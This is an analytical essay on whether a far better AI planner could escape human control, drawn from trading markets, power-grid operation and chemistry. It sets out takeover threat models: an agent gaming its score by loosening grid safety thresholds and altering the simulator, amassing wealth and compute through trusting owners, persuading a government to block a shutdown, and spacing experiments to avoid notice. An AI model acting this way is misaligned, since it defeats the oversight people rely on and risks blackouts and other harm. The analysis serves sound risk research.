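To see how this limits profit, suppose a trader correctly expects a share to gain 1%, and every $1 million of buying adds 0.1% to the average price paid. The expected profit on a purchase of Q million dollars is

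Q × (1% − 0.1% × Q)

The table compares this trader with one who finds shares that will gain 2%.

| Amount invested | Profit with an expected gain of 1% | Profit with an expected gain of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9,000 | $19,000 |
| $5 million | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| $10 million | $0 | $100,000 |
| $20 million | −$200,000 | $0 |

The first trader does best by investing $5 million and the second by investing $10 million. Doubling the quality of the prediction quadruples the largest possible profit, from $25,000 to $100,000. But at either level of skill, investing more than the best amount reduces profit. A trader can avoid this limit by spreading money across many separate opportunities, if there are enough of them.

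### A lasting advantage with a limit on its size

The strongest evidence that skill can beat markets for decades is the Medallion Fund of Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, without one losing year. A fund with an even chance of gaining or losing each year would gain 31 years in a row about once in two billion attempts. Even a fund with a 70% chance of gaining each year would do so only about once in 63,000 attempts, and only some 3,000 hedge funds existed in 1998.

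The investors keep less than 66% because the fund charges fees of 5% of the money invested and 44% of the profits, according to Duprey's *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026). That would leave about (66 − 5) × 0.56 = 34%, close to the annual return of 35–40% after costs reported in Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). Duprey also reports that returns before fees rose after Simons stepped back in 2010, so the advantage seems to come more from the organisation and its methods than from one exceptional person.

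A fund growing this fast would soon have more money than it could invest at the same return. Morningstar calculates that $10,000 would have become $100 million over Medallion's first 29 years. At the same rate, a fund that began with $100 million and kept all its profits would have reached $1 trillion. Renaissance limits Medallion's size instead. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* quotes Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about the firm, listing "a willingness to cap the fund" among the reasons for its success. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success*, only employees and a few other people connected to the firm can invest. Renaissance's other funds do well but not extraordinarily, which suggests that even this firm could not extend its advantage to everything it trades.

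Suppose an AI agent traded as well as Medallion, started with $1 million and faced a limit of $10 billion. It would have to multiply its money by 10,000, which takes

ln(10,000) / ln(1.66) ≈ 18 years

The exact limit hardly matters, since doubling it adds only 1.4 years to the time needed to reach it. The estimate is slightly optimistic because returns that vary around an average of 66% compound to less than a steady 66%. At the limit, the agent would earn about $6.6 billion a year, but its income would stop growing.

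Eighteen years is a long time for people to notice, but the figure depends heavily on the rate of return. An agent that doubled its money every month would need just over thirteen months. Nobody is known to have sustained anything like that rate, although small accounts have the advantage of barely moving prices. Medallion is therefore good evidence that better planning can still earn more in markets and that the rewards eventually stop compounding, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a far better trader could reach the limit.

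### Long-Term Capital Management and borrowed money

A trader can speed up this growth by borrowing. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, winners of the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999) described its history in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*. The fund earned about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20% in 1997. One of its main strategies was to buy a security and sell a similar but more expensive one, expecting the gap between their prices to shrink.

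At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors, leaving $4.8 billion of capital, but apparently kept its positions the same size. By the end of August 1998 it held more than $125 billion of assets. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, was about 26 to 1 even on the capital it had in January. At that ratio, a 1% loss on the assets costs 26% of the capital, and a loss of less than 4% wipes it out.

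In August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world moved their money into safer assets, and the gaps LTCM had expected to shrink grew wider in many markets at once. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month, which was only about 1.4% of its assets but 44% of the capital it had left at the end of July.

The fund could not easily get out of trouble by selling its positions. In a few futures markets it held well over 10% of all outstanding contracts, so large sales would have pushed prices further against it. Its trading partners also demanded as much collateral as they could get. On 23 September, in negotiations hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund and operational control. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) reports that the fund lost over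 90% of its capital that year.

The Working Group found that LTCM's models had underestimated both the risks it was taking and the effect of its own positions on markets. A better planner might have foreseen both, or at least borrowed less. But LTCM's expertise could not protect it from the conditions attached to borrowed money. Once the losses mounted, the firms that had financed the trades took over the fund within days.

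LTCM's rise supports the other side of the argument. The same firms had settled for very little information about its risks because they admired its partners and record and wanted its business. None of them had an effective check on its overall size. By September 1998, LTCM estimated that its default could cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion, which gave them a strong reason to keep it from failing. An AI agent with an excellent record might likewise borrow heavily with little scrutiny, and become very expensive to shut down before anyone had seen its full position.

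### Stopping a market for five seconds

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in 20 minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. In findings published that September, the staffs of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the crash to one large sale on a day when markets were already nervous (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

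WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how a trader set out to protect an investment in shares by selling 75,000 "E-mini" futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but fast trading programs can also raise the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. If this raises the volume from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, the program increases its sales from 900 to 2,700 a minute, even though there are no new buyers who intend to hold the contracts.

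By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes none of them (IFM, 2011). Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover. The program kept selling as the price rose, until 2:51.

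The pause is a counterexample to one reading of Yudkowsky's comparison. Hardly anyone can improve on the E-mini's price as a forecast of its next movement, yet a simple rule stopped the market. The exchange could do this without a better forecast because every trade in the contract had to pass through its computers, and without anyone reacting within seconds because people had chosen the rule in advance. A market has no plan to prevent a halt, whereas an instrumentally efficient agent would prevent one if it could. But whether it could depends on which systems it can control, and being efficient does not give it access to the exchange's computers.

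Such rules protect only the markets they cover. While the E-mini recovered, a second crisis hit individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a penny. Regulators then introduced temporary circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share and its linked options after an extreme price movement. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee proposed keeping these pauses, with changes, among 14 suggestions. A planner that knew the threshold could also stay just below it, as one of the attacks on the humanoid robot did. The program that caused the flash crash did not try to avoid triggering the safeguard.

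### AI models trading with real money

Several teams gave language models real money to trade with in 2025 and 2026. The company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, first with cryptocurrencies and then with US technology shares. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances of the first contest, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) covers the later ones. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models use the exchange Kalshi to bet on events such as elections, sports and the weather. In the largest trial, described in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), members of the public funded accounts in which copies of a single model traded "memecoins", which are highly speculative cryptocurrencies.

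| Trial | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | 6 models with $10,000 each, just over two weeks | Two gained and four lost; together they lost 30% |
| Alpha Arena, technology shares | 8 models in 4 contests, $10,000 per contest, two weeks | 6 of 32 results were profitable; about a third of the money was gone |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 6 models with $10,000 each, 57 days, 2,916 trades | Every model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% |
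| Memecoin accounts | 3,505 accounts, 21 days, about 300,000 actions | 16.2% were profitable; the median account lost about half |

These models clearly lacked Medallion's skill, and some of their mistakes were elementary. Nof1's founder said they traded too often, at the wrong times and in the wrong amounts. In one stock-trading contest, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades, while the best performer, Grok, made 158. In Prediction Arena, models that did more research did no better, and the accuracy of a model's first bet on a question mattered much more. Results also depend a lot on the setting. Four of the same six models lost less than 2% on another exchange, Polymarket, where they could choose among many more questions.

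Trading costs can cause large losses even when the trades are otherwise harmless. The memecoin accounts paid 2.3% each time they exchanged one currency for another. At that rate, an account that bought and sold with its whole balance fifteen times would lose about half of it, even if prices never moved.

The memecoin trial also shows how copies of one model can interfere with each other's trades. In a single hour, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token. Many small accounts buying at once drive up the price, as one large trader would. An AI agent therefore can't escape the limit on size just by dividing its money among copies of itself.

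None of these trials lasted long enough to measure modest skill. Investors often judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary. To distinguish a true annual ratio of S from luck with the usual statistical confidence takes about

(2/S)² years

A very good trader with a ratio of 1 would need four years to stand out, and one with a ratio of 3 would need more than five months. In two weeks, only a trader with a ratio above 10 would. The contests can reveal large, consistent losses but would probably miss a small advantage.

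Testing strategies on past prices gives faster answers, but many of them are wrong. If a program tries 1,000 useless strategies and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about 50 will pass. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes strategies and fixed code tests them on three separate periods, the third of which can be used only once. One proposal had a Sharpe ratio near 3 in the first two periods but only 0.26 in the third. Most of the other ideas also failed, but two results survived.

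The trials used models from before spring 2026, and AI forecasters have since matched professionals on Metaculus. But better forecasts don't guarantee better trades, because a trader profits only from forecasts that are more accurate than the market price. Barton and colleagues also gave three newer models 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions.

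ThinkAdvisor quotes two investors who think public contests understate what AI can do. Jim Moran expects the same agents to do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and lower trading costs. Alexander Izydorczyk knows of no AI trading program with a lasting advantage, but he warns that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while", because their owners will keep them secret. If he is right, public evidence that AI agents can get rich by trading will come late.

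### When money becomes control

Money is useful only while other people accept it. Courts and regulators can order a bank to freeze an account, and most countries require banks to identify the people who own and control each account. An AI agent has no legal identity and normally cannot open an account in its own name. Developers can add stricter limits. In Prediction Arena, software checked every trade, and the agents could not borrow, raise more capital or move money out of their accounts. Even an agent that became the best trader in the world could have used its profits only to place more bets.

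Cryptocurrency weakens some of these controls, because anyone who holds the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it, and no bank can refuse the payment. But most sellers of computers, buildings and labour still want ordinary money, and the large exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually check their customers' identities.

An agent that works through willing people avoids most of these obstacles. The owners of the memecoin accounts deposited 4,984 ether, a major cryptocurrency, for an AI model to trade. People like them can pass identity checks, sign contracts and buy property, and banks have no reason to freeze the accounts of law-abiding customers who are making money. But people can also change their minds, and by the end of the trial the owners had withdrawn ether equal to 92% of their deposits. The agents did not prevent the withdrawals.

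Suppose an agent as skilled as Medallion managed $10 billion for such clients and charged Renaissance's fees. The fees would come to about $3.2 billion a year. That money would legally belong to the agent's owner, so the agent could use it only by persuading the owner to spend it as the agent wished. This might not be difficult if every proposal looked like ordinary business, such as renting more computers, hiring staff or investing in a laboratory. An owner who had become rich by following the agent's advice would have good reason to continue. LTCM's lenders relaxed their scrutiny for similar reasons.

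Finance therefore partly supports the headroom and resources conditions. Skilled traders can earn a great deal, but competition and price movements slow the growth of large fortunes, and rivals with similar AI tools would compete for the same profits. An agent could also make money in ways that avoid the limits on trading, such as selling software or advice, or stealing. Markets provide no evidence of conflict, because traders who want each other's money still follow the same exchange's rules.

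People can freeze an agent's bank accounts, but they will do so only if they have a reason to. If they discovered a conflict with the agent while its wealth was still in those accounts, they could take most of it away within days. This would be much harder if the agent had already spent the money on computers in several countries, bought through companies whose directors still trusted it.

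## Electricity grids: handing over operation and depending on supply

Any computers that an AI agent bought would need electricity, which people supply for now. People depend on electricity too, and grid operators already leave much of the planning to software that does it far better than they could. The grid can therefore be used to argue both for and against a loss of human control. People who let AI systems run the grid might become unable to manage without them, but people could also cut off power to any AI system that still depended on humans to supply it.

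### How software schedules power stations

Economic dispatch means deciding how much each power station should produce. US law, as quoted by the Department of Energy, defines it as running power stations "to produce energy at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers", within the limits of the stations and lines.

An example from Hedman's *Summer Tutorial* (2025) has two stations. A town uses 110 megawatts (MW). Station A, some distance away, produces electricity for $50 per megawatt-hour, and station B, in the town, produces it for $60. The line from A to the town can carry at most 100 MW. We can find the best schedule in four steps:

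1. Give as much work as possible to the cheaper station. If A supplied all 110 MW, the cost would be $5,500 an hour.
2. Check the line. It can't carry 110 MW, so A may send only 100.
3. Get the other 10 MW from B. The cost is 100 × $50 + 10 × $60 = $5,600 an hour.
4. Set the price at each place to the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. This is $50 at A but $60 in the town, because only B can meet any extra demand.

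A person could do this on paper, but adding a third location can make the answer surprising. Electricity spreads over every path open to it, so an operator cannot choose which line it takes. In another of Hedman's examples, lines connect three places in a triangle, and their stations charge $50, $70 and $100 per megawatt-hour. One line is already full, and turning up the $50 station alone would overload it. The cheapest way to deliver one more megawatt to the most expensive place is to turn the $50 station down by 1 MW and the $70 station up by 2 MW, which costs an extra 2 × $70 − $50 = $90 an hour.

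Real grids are much larger. *On Mixed Integer Programming Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018) describes the schedules that operators make a day ahead, which cover hundreds or thousands of power stations, hour by hour, for 36 to 48 hours. Even 100 stations, each on or off in each of 48 hours, have 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible schedules, a number with 1,445 digits. Operators want a good schedule within 10 to 15 minutes.

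In 2005, US operators began replacing their approximate methods with more exact optimisation, which saves an estimated $5 billion a year. That saving is relative to earlier software, so the advantage over scheduling by hand must be much greater. There may be more to gain in speed. *Operations Research Meets AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that standard programs need about 100 seconds to schedule even a small test system for 72 hours, and that machine learning might find a nearly optimal schedule in about one second.

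### Why operators don't lose control of this software

The dispatch software plans far better than the people who use it, and its decisions direct enormous amounts of energy. Its users stay in control because they and others define every part of the problem, and the software only solves it. Chen (2024) lists the software's inputs at PJM, a large US grid operator: forecasts of demand, the prices that stations bid, the limits of stations and lines, and reliability requirements. The output is mainly a production level for each station and a set of prices. Ferris (2026) notes in *Markets and Pricing* that a federal regulator writes the market's rules. The software also plans only a short time ahead, between five minutes and 24 hours according to PJM's *SCED Overview*.

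The software searches only over how much power each station should produce, much as Stockfish searches only over chess moves. None of the schedules it compares would keep the operator from replacing the software.

A schedule is also much easier to check than to find. A second program can add up the cost and confirm that supply meets demand and no line is overloaded, even if nobody understands why this schedule beats the others. Optimisation software usually also calculates a cost that no schedule could go below, so the operator knows the most that a better schedule could save.

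Checking matters because the software exploits any gap in its instructions. If the engineers forgot the line limit in the first example, the software would plan to send 110 MW down a line that can carry 100. Operators deliberately leave out most line limits because including them all would make the problem too slow to solve. They then test the schedule against a more realistic model of the grid, add any limits it breaks, and run the software again. The proxy objective is always incomplete, but operators correct it before the schedule takes effect.

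Economic dispatch is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that people can't control a much better planner. Of the six conditions for active loss of control, it meets headroom and little else. It is weaker evidence about an agent that can choose its own methods, since the dispatch software stays under control mainly because it cannot choose its own.

### An agent that maintains the grid's software

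Marklund and colleagues illustrate their theorem on imperfect objectives with an electricity company that uses a highly capable coding agent to develop and maintain the software that manages its grid. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular simulation tests of performance and risk.

Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and protective equipment shuts down part of the grid. The agent loosens the thresholds, and outages fall. The looser settings would fail the simulation tests, so the agent changes the simulator as well. Both parts of its score now look excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

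The harm from looser shutdown thresholds could go unnoticed for years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company has 20 protective shutdowns a year, each costing $1 million, and that once every five years, on average, one of them prevents a $1 billion blackout. Loosening the thresholds saves $20 million a year but adds an average of $200 million a year in blackout costs. With a 20% chance of a blackout each year, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that three years will pass without one. By then the company may have rewarded the agent with more authority.

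Like the untrained robot that falls over, an incompetent agent would do little damage here, because the company's engineers would probably reject its changes.

Any sensible company would keep the thresholds and the simulator where the agent can't edit them, which would restore much of what makes dispatch software safe. Marklund and colleagues accept that a company can usually rule out a particular failure once somebody has thought of it, but they doubt that anyone could list all the possible failures in advance. Forbidding all changes to safety settings is also hard, because some settings are wrong. In the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 2025, some power plants disconnected too readily, and looser settings at those plants would have helped. An engineer reviewing the agent's proposals would have to tell a useful change from a disastrous one that looked almost the same.

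In this hypothetical example, the agent changes the simulator and so disables the test that would have shown people that they needed to step in. This is close to active loss of control, even though the agent never fights anyone and is only trying to improve its score.

### Twenty-two seconds in Spain

People can also lose control of a grid because they no longer have the time or skill to run it themselves. The blackout of 28 April 2025, which left more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal without power, shows how quickly a grid can fail. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) does not list AI among the causes.

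The underlying problem was high voltage. Operators manage voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When they produced less, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Other plants then disconnected to protect their equipment, and the loss of those plants raised the voltage further.

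The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise in many parts of the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
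| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

The two countries fell out of sync with the rest of the European grid only 22 seconds after the first large disconnection. Operators could have been helped by more shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff ran out of time to connect the rest by hand. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier because the voltage had dipped while power was swinging back and forth across the European grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that the standard procedure for calming those swings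 made the high voltage worse.

Nobody can diagnose a new kind of failure in 22 seconds, so grids rely on automatic protection that people set up beforehand. One such system disconnects some customers when there is too little generation to supply everyone. It worked as designed on 28 April, but it could not stop a collapse that began with high voltage. The panel recommends automating more, by letting the reactors switch on automatically and adding defences against sudden changes in voltage.

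People keep control of this kind of automation as long as they choose and check its settings. In Spain the checking was poor. Several large conventional power stations often failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, and Bialek (2026) notes they faced no penalty for this. Protection systems at some plants disconnected them at voltages they were supposed to withstand. Grid operators could neither see nor control most rooftop solar panels, many of which also disconnected.

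The blackout also shows why early detection may not be enough. According to UKERC, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had already recognised that renewable plants ought to help control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. It had noticed the weakness in time but lacked the authority to fix it alone. Red Eléctrica denies any fault, and Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) quotes its response that "Red Eléctrica did not fail."

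### Whether staff could still take over

After the collapse, engineers had to restart the grid, partly through "black starts", in which a power station starts up without outside power. Attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day.

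Equipment problems caused much of this. Phones failed, some stations would not start, and solar plants that nobody could control destabilized the small areas where engineers had restored power. But practice matters too. Europe had not had a blackout this severe for over twenty years, so an engineer could spend most of a career without restarting a grid. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years.

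At present, staff at least get daily practice in ordinary operation. If AI systems took over that work as well, staff would have to learn nearly everything from exercises. Their skills could fade, as the doctors' ability to find tumours did, and they might go years between real emergencies. They would also train on simulators, and if an agent had altered the simulator to improve its score, as in Marklund and colleagues' example, they would be practising on a model that did not match the real grid.

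They would also need spare generating capacity. In the two-station example, the town could keep its supply without any planning by taking all 110 MW from station B, if B is large enough. That would cost $6,600 an hour, 18% more than the best schedule. But the best schedule uses only 10 MW of B's capacity, which makes the rest look wasteful. An owner who trusted the software might replace B with a much smaller station, and the town would then depend on the line and on whatever managed it. People can lose the ability to take back a task through a series of sensible savings like this one, without anyone deciding to give up that ability.

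### What an AI system would need to run without people

AI systems depend on the same grid, because they run on chips in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs. People do most of the work of providing these, or make the machines that do it. An agent that deliberately caused a lasting blackout would soon shut itself down.

This gives a hostile agent a strong reason to keep the grid and its workers going until it can manage without them, but it doesn't protect people from accidents. The coding agent in the example never intended a blackout. An agent that cares only about this year's outage figures also might not care whether it is still running afterwards.

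If people stopped working, an AI system could keep running only until the first of its essential supplies ran out. Chips might last a long time. If 5% failed every year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years. But those chips would be useless as soon as the power stations ran out of fuel or the cooling pumps broke down. To keep running indefinitely, the system would need robots that could mine materials, make chips, maintain power stations and build more robots.

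Whether such a robot workforce could sustain itself depends on two rates. Let b be the number of new robots that each robot adds per year, after all the other essential work is done, and let d be the fraction that wear out. The workforce changes each year by a factor of

1 + b − d

If d is 0.2 and b is 0.1, a million robots shrink to about 350,000 in ten years. If b is 0.4, they grow to about 6.2 million. A fairly small improvement in productivity is therefore enough to turn a workforce that dies out into one that grows without human help.

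The main argument for a late date is that nearly complete automation is not enough. If a self-sufficient economy needs 1,000 different components, and robots have an independent 99.9% chance of being able to make each one, the chance that they can make all of them is only 37%. Advanced chips are probably the hardest case, since making them takes extremely specialised machines and materials from suppliers in many countries. New factories also take time to build and get working, however good the plans are.

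Those who expect an earlier date can reply that a good planner would redesign the economy around what its robots can do. An AI system doesn't need farms, clothes or most of the other things people make, and it could use older, simpler chips. If it needed only 100 components, the chance of making all of them would rise to 90%, and it could stockpile the few it couldn't make. AI systems could also help to design better robots, which would raise b. Two people who agree on how fast AI software is improving but disagree about manufacturing can therefore differ by decades on when it could run without human labour.

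An agent could gain a great deal of power before becoming fully self-sufficient, because it could pay people to do the work, or their employers could pay them on its behalf. Technicians already repair data centres as part of their job, and they would continue unless someone gave them a reason to stop. The agent would need full self-sufficiency only if it had to survive people refusing to help it.

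### When dependence gives people leverage

As long as AI systems need human labour, people could in principle stop a hostile one by withholding that labour, but only if enough of them do so at the same time.

In a hypothetical case, an agent runs in data centres in five countries and can carry on as long as one of them supplies it with power. Each country expects to suffer $100 billion of harm unless all five switch the agent off, and switching it off costs each of them $30 billion. If they all act, each is $70 billion better off. A country that acts alone pays the $30 billion and suffers the harm anyway, so none of them should go first unless it trusts the others to follow. An agreement would solve this if they all saw the danger the same way. But if one government expected only $20 billion of harm, it would leave its data centres on, and the other four would gain nothing by switching theirs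 off. An agent good at persuasion would therefore need to convince only one government that the harm would be this small.

The cost of switching AI off will probably rise as people use it for more things. If it exceeded $100 billion in this example, no country would switch off even with a perfect agreement. The 2025 blackout disrupted trains, traffic lights and telephones for less than a day, and nobody would choose to repeat it to avert a danger that might not be real. If AI systems also ran the grid, people might be unable to shut them down without causing a blackout.

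People would also be giving up leverage over one another. Chin and colleagues summarise a 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues that economies and states could gradually stop serving human preferences until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen, for example, if governments and companies stopped needing workers. They now have a practical reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content, and strikes seriously threaten them. If AI systems did the work, that reason would weaken, even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

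Much therefore depends on whether AI systems become independent of people before people become dependent on them. If people could still manage without AI while AI still needed people, they could accept the consequences of switching it off. They would be in a much worse position if the economy already relied on AI by the time robots could replace the last technicians.

Governments can prepare for a shutdown while it is still easy. They could agree which data centres to disconnect and in what order, keep the staff and spare power stations needed to run essential services without AI, and rehearse the procedure. They would need to choose the order carefully, because data centres use so much power that disconnecting many at once would leave power lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. Spain's operators saw this effect when they reduced the flow on their lines.

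## Chemistry: plans that need experiments

People could constrain an AI system by refusing to run its power stations, but only while it still needed people to run them. In some accounts of AI takeover, the agent ends this dependence by inventing a decisive new material or device. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI begins by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories. The proteins they send back assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds more advanced machines. If every design worked the first time, the plan might take only days or weeks.

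titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish with an extra queen, works in computational physics and replied to this account in 2023. An AI can look up every law of physics that matters for the plan. But calculating exactly what those laws imply for a particular material usually takes far more computation than anyone could perform, however well they reason. The AI would have to approximate and then experiment to find its mistakes, which would take time and might attract attention.

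### Why chemists use approximations

titotal's main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, a single equation, published by Erwin Schrödinger in 1926, gives the answer for any material.

Electrons repel one another, so nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. Suppose we divide space into 10 steps in each direction, which makes 1,000 points. Describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, one for each point. Describing two takes a million, one for each pair of points, and every further electron multiplies the total by a thousand. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

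Chemists therefore solve easier equations. The most popular approach, density functional theory, uses the overall density of electrons and approximates how they affect one another. Its simplest version, LDA, treats each electron as if the others were spread evenly around it. LDA is fast, but it typically gives band gaps that are too small by a factor of two or more. A more accurate method, GW, was still wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide in the results titotal cites.

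The work grows as the third power of the number of electrons for LDA and as the fourth power for GW. titotal's rough comparison starts from an LDA calculation that takes one minute on a 128-core computer:

| Electrons | Time with LDA | Time with GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

According to titotal, no method available at the time could guarantee a band gap to within 1% for an arbitrary material.

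Simulating some reactions requires even more accurate methods. One participant in the online discussion, who runs a molecular nanotechnology company, said that simulating the assembly of machines atom by atom requires methods whose computing time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size. Doubling the size multiplies the computing time by 2⁷ = 128. If ten atoms take an hour, twenty take five days, forty take nearly two years, and eighty take about 240 years. Even a computer a thousand times as fast could handle a molecule only 2.7 times as large in the same time.

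A better method would help far more. If someone found an equally accurate one whose computing time grew only as the third power of the number of atoms, eighty atoms would take three weeks. So intelligence could be worth more than hardware here, if such a method exists. titotal points out that mathematics limits how accurate anyone can be in a given time, but nobody knows where that limit lies.

It is also hard to tell how wrong a calculation is from the calculation alone. Every approximation leaves something out, and the same omission can barely affect the result for one material and make it badly wrong for another. The nanotechnology entrepreneur said that simulations of some assembly reactions that used little computing power had given very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. Even an exact solution would describe only an ideal crystal, while a real block of silicon contains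 impurities that somebody has to measure.

### Ten steps that all have to work

Small errors matter more in a long plan. If each step of a ten-step plan has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of working. titotal divided Yudkowsky's plan into five steps and guessed that there was a more than 99% chance that at least one would be impossible without substantial experiments. titotal did not conclude that takeover was impossible, and doubted that a real AI would choose this plan.

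The 35% applies only if the agent gets one attempt at each step. If it can check the result and try again, it will eventually complete the plan, as long as no failure is irreversible and nobody stops it. The next table adds an invented 2% chance that people notice each attempt.

| Chance that one attempt at a step works | Chance that all ten steps work first time | Average number of attempts with retries | Chance that people notice before the plan is complete |
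|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 11 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 20 | 33% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 100 | 84% |

At a 90% success rate, checking the results almost removes the problem and takes only about one extra attempt. At 10%, the agent needs so many attempts that people will probably notice. Better planning still helps an agent that has to experiment, because if more of its designs work, it has fewer tests to hide.

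The time a plan takes depends more on the number of rounds of testing than on the number of tests. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each attempt at a step takes two weeks and has a 10% chance of working. Testing one design at a time would take nearly four years on average. An agent that tested 50 different designs at once would have a 99.5% chance of completing a step in each two-week round, so it could probably finish all ten in about five months. But it would have to run 500 tests, which would take more equipment, materials and helpers.

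### Shortcuts learned from earlier experiments

Several readers objected that titotal's argument would also have ruled out AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape a protein folds into. A detailed simulation of folding must advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, and proteins can take a thousandth of a second to fold, so it would need about a trillion steps. AlphaFold instead learned from known proteins to predict the final shape directly, and it did far better than earlier approximations. An AI might find similar shortcuts for materials.

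titotal replied that AlphaFold only showed that the limit for proteins was higher than people had thought. Its predictions were roughly 90% accurate, not 99.9%, and success with one problem doesn't show that a different one is equally easy. Another commenter thought AlphaFold might do worse on invented proteins, because it relied partly on comparing related proteins that had evolved in nature.

Leaving aside the general question of difficulty, I think the nanotechnology entrepreneur made a stronger point in saying that AlphaFold's shortcut depended on experiments people had already done.

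AlphaFold learned from a public collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. No comparable collection exists for machines that nobody has built. An AI could train on simulations instead, but it would also learn their errors.

A critic answered that a superintelligence might notice regularities in existing data that people had missed, or find a restricted class of designs that were easier to predict. There is some evidence for this. The entrepreneur knew of a model trained on simulations of crystals that also worked very well for liquids and gases. The entrepreneur also accepted that AI could develop useful shortcuts for molecular machines, but only with new experiments.

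Another participant proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, think for a billion years. They can't run useful experiments, and their computers can perform only 10³⁰ operations in total, which would take the largest supercomputer about 30,000 years. The participant gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing the technology. The entrepreneur gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

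That comparison fits facts that can't be learned from existing records, such as the impurities in a particular block of silicon. It fits less well when a known equation determines the answer, because then the scientists need more computation, not more information, and a clever method can reduce the amount they need. The two sides would have to examine a specific design to learn which kind of obstacle matters more.

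### Hard problems with easy cases

Computer science offers a more general argument that planning has limits. Many planning problems are NP-hard, and nobody has a method that solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Earlier in 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that researchers had no viable approach to settling it.

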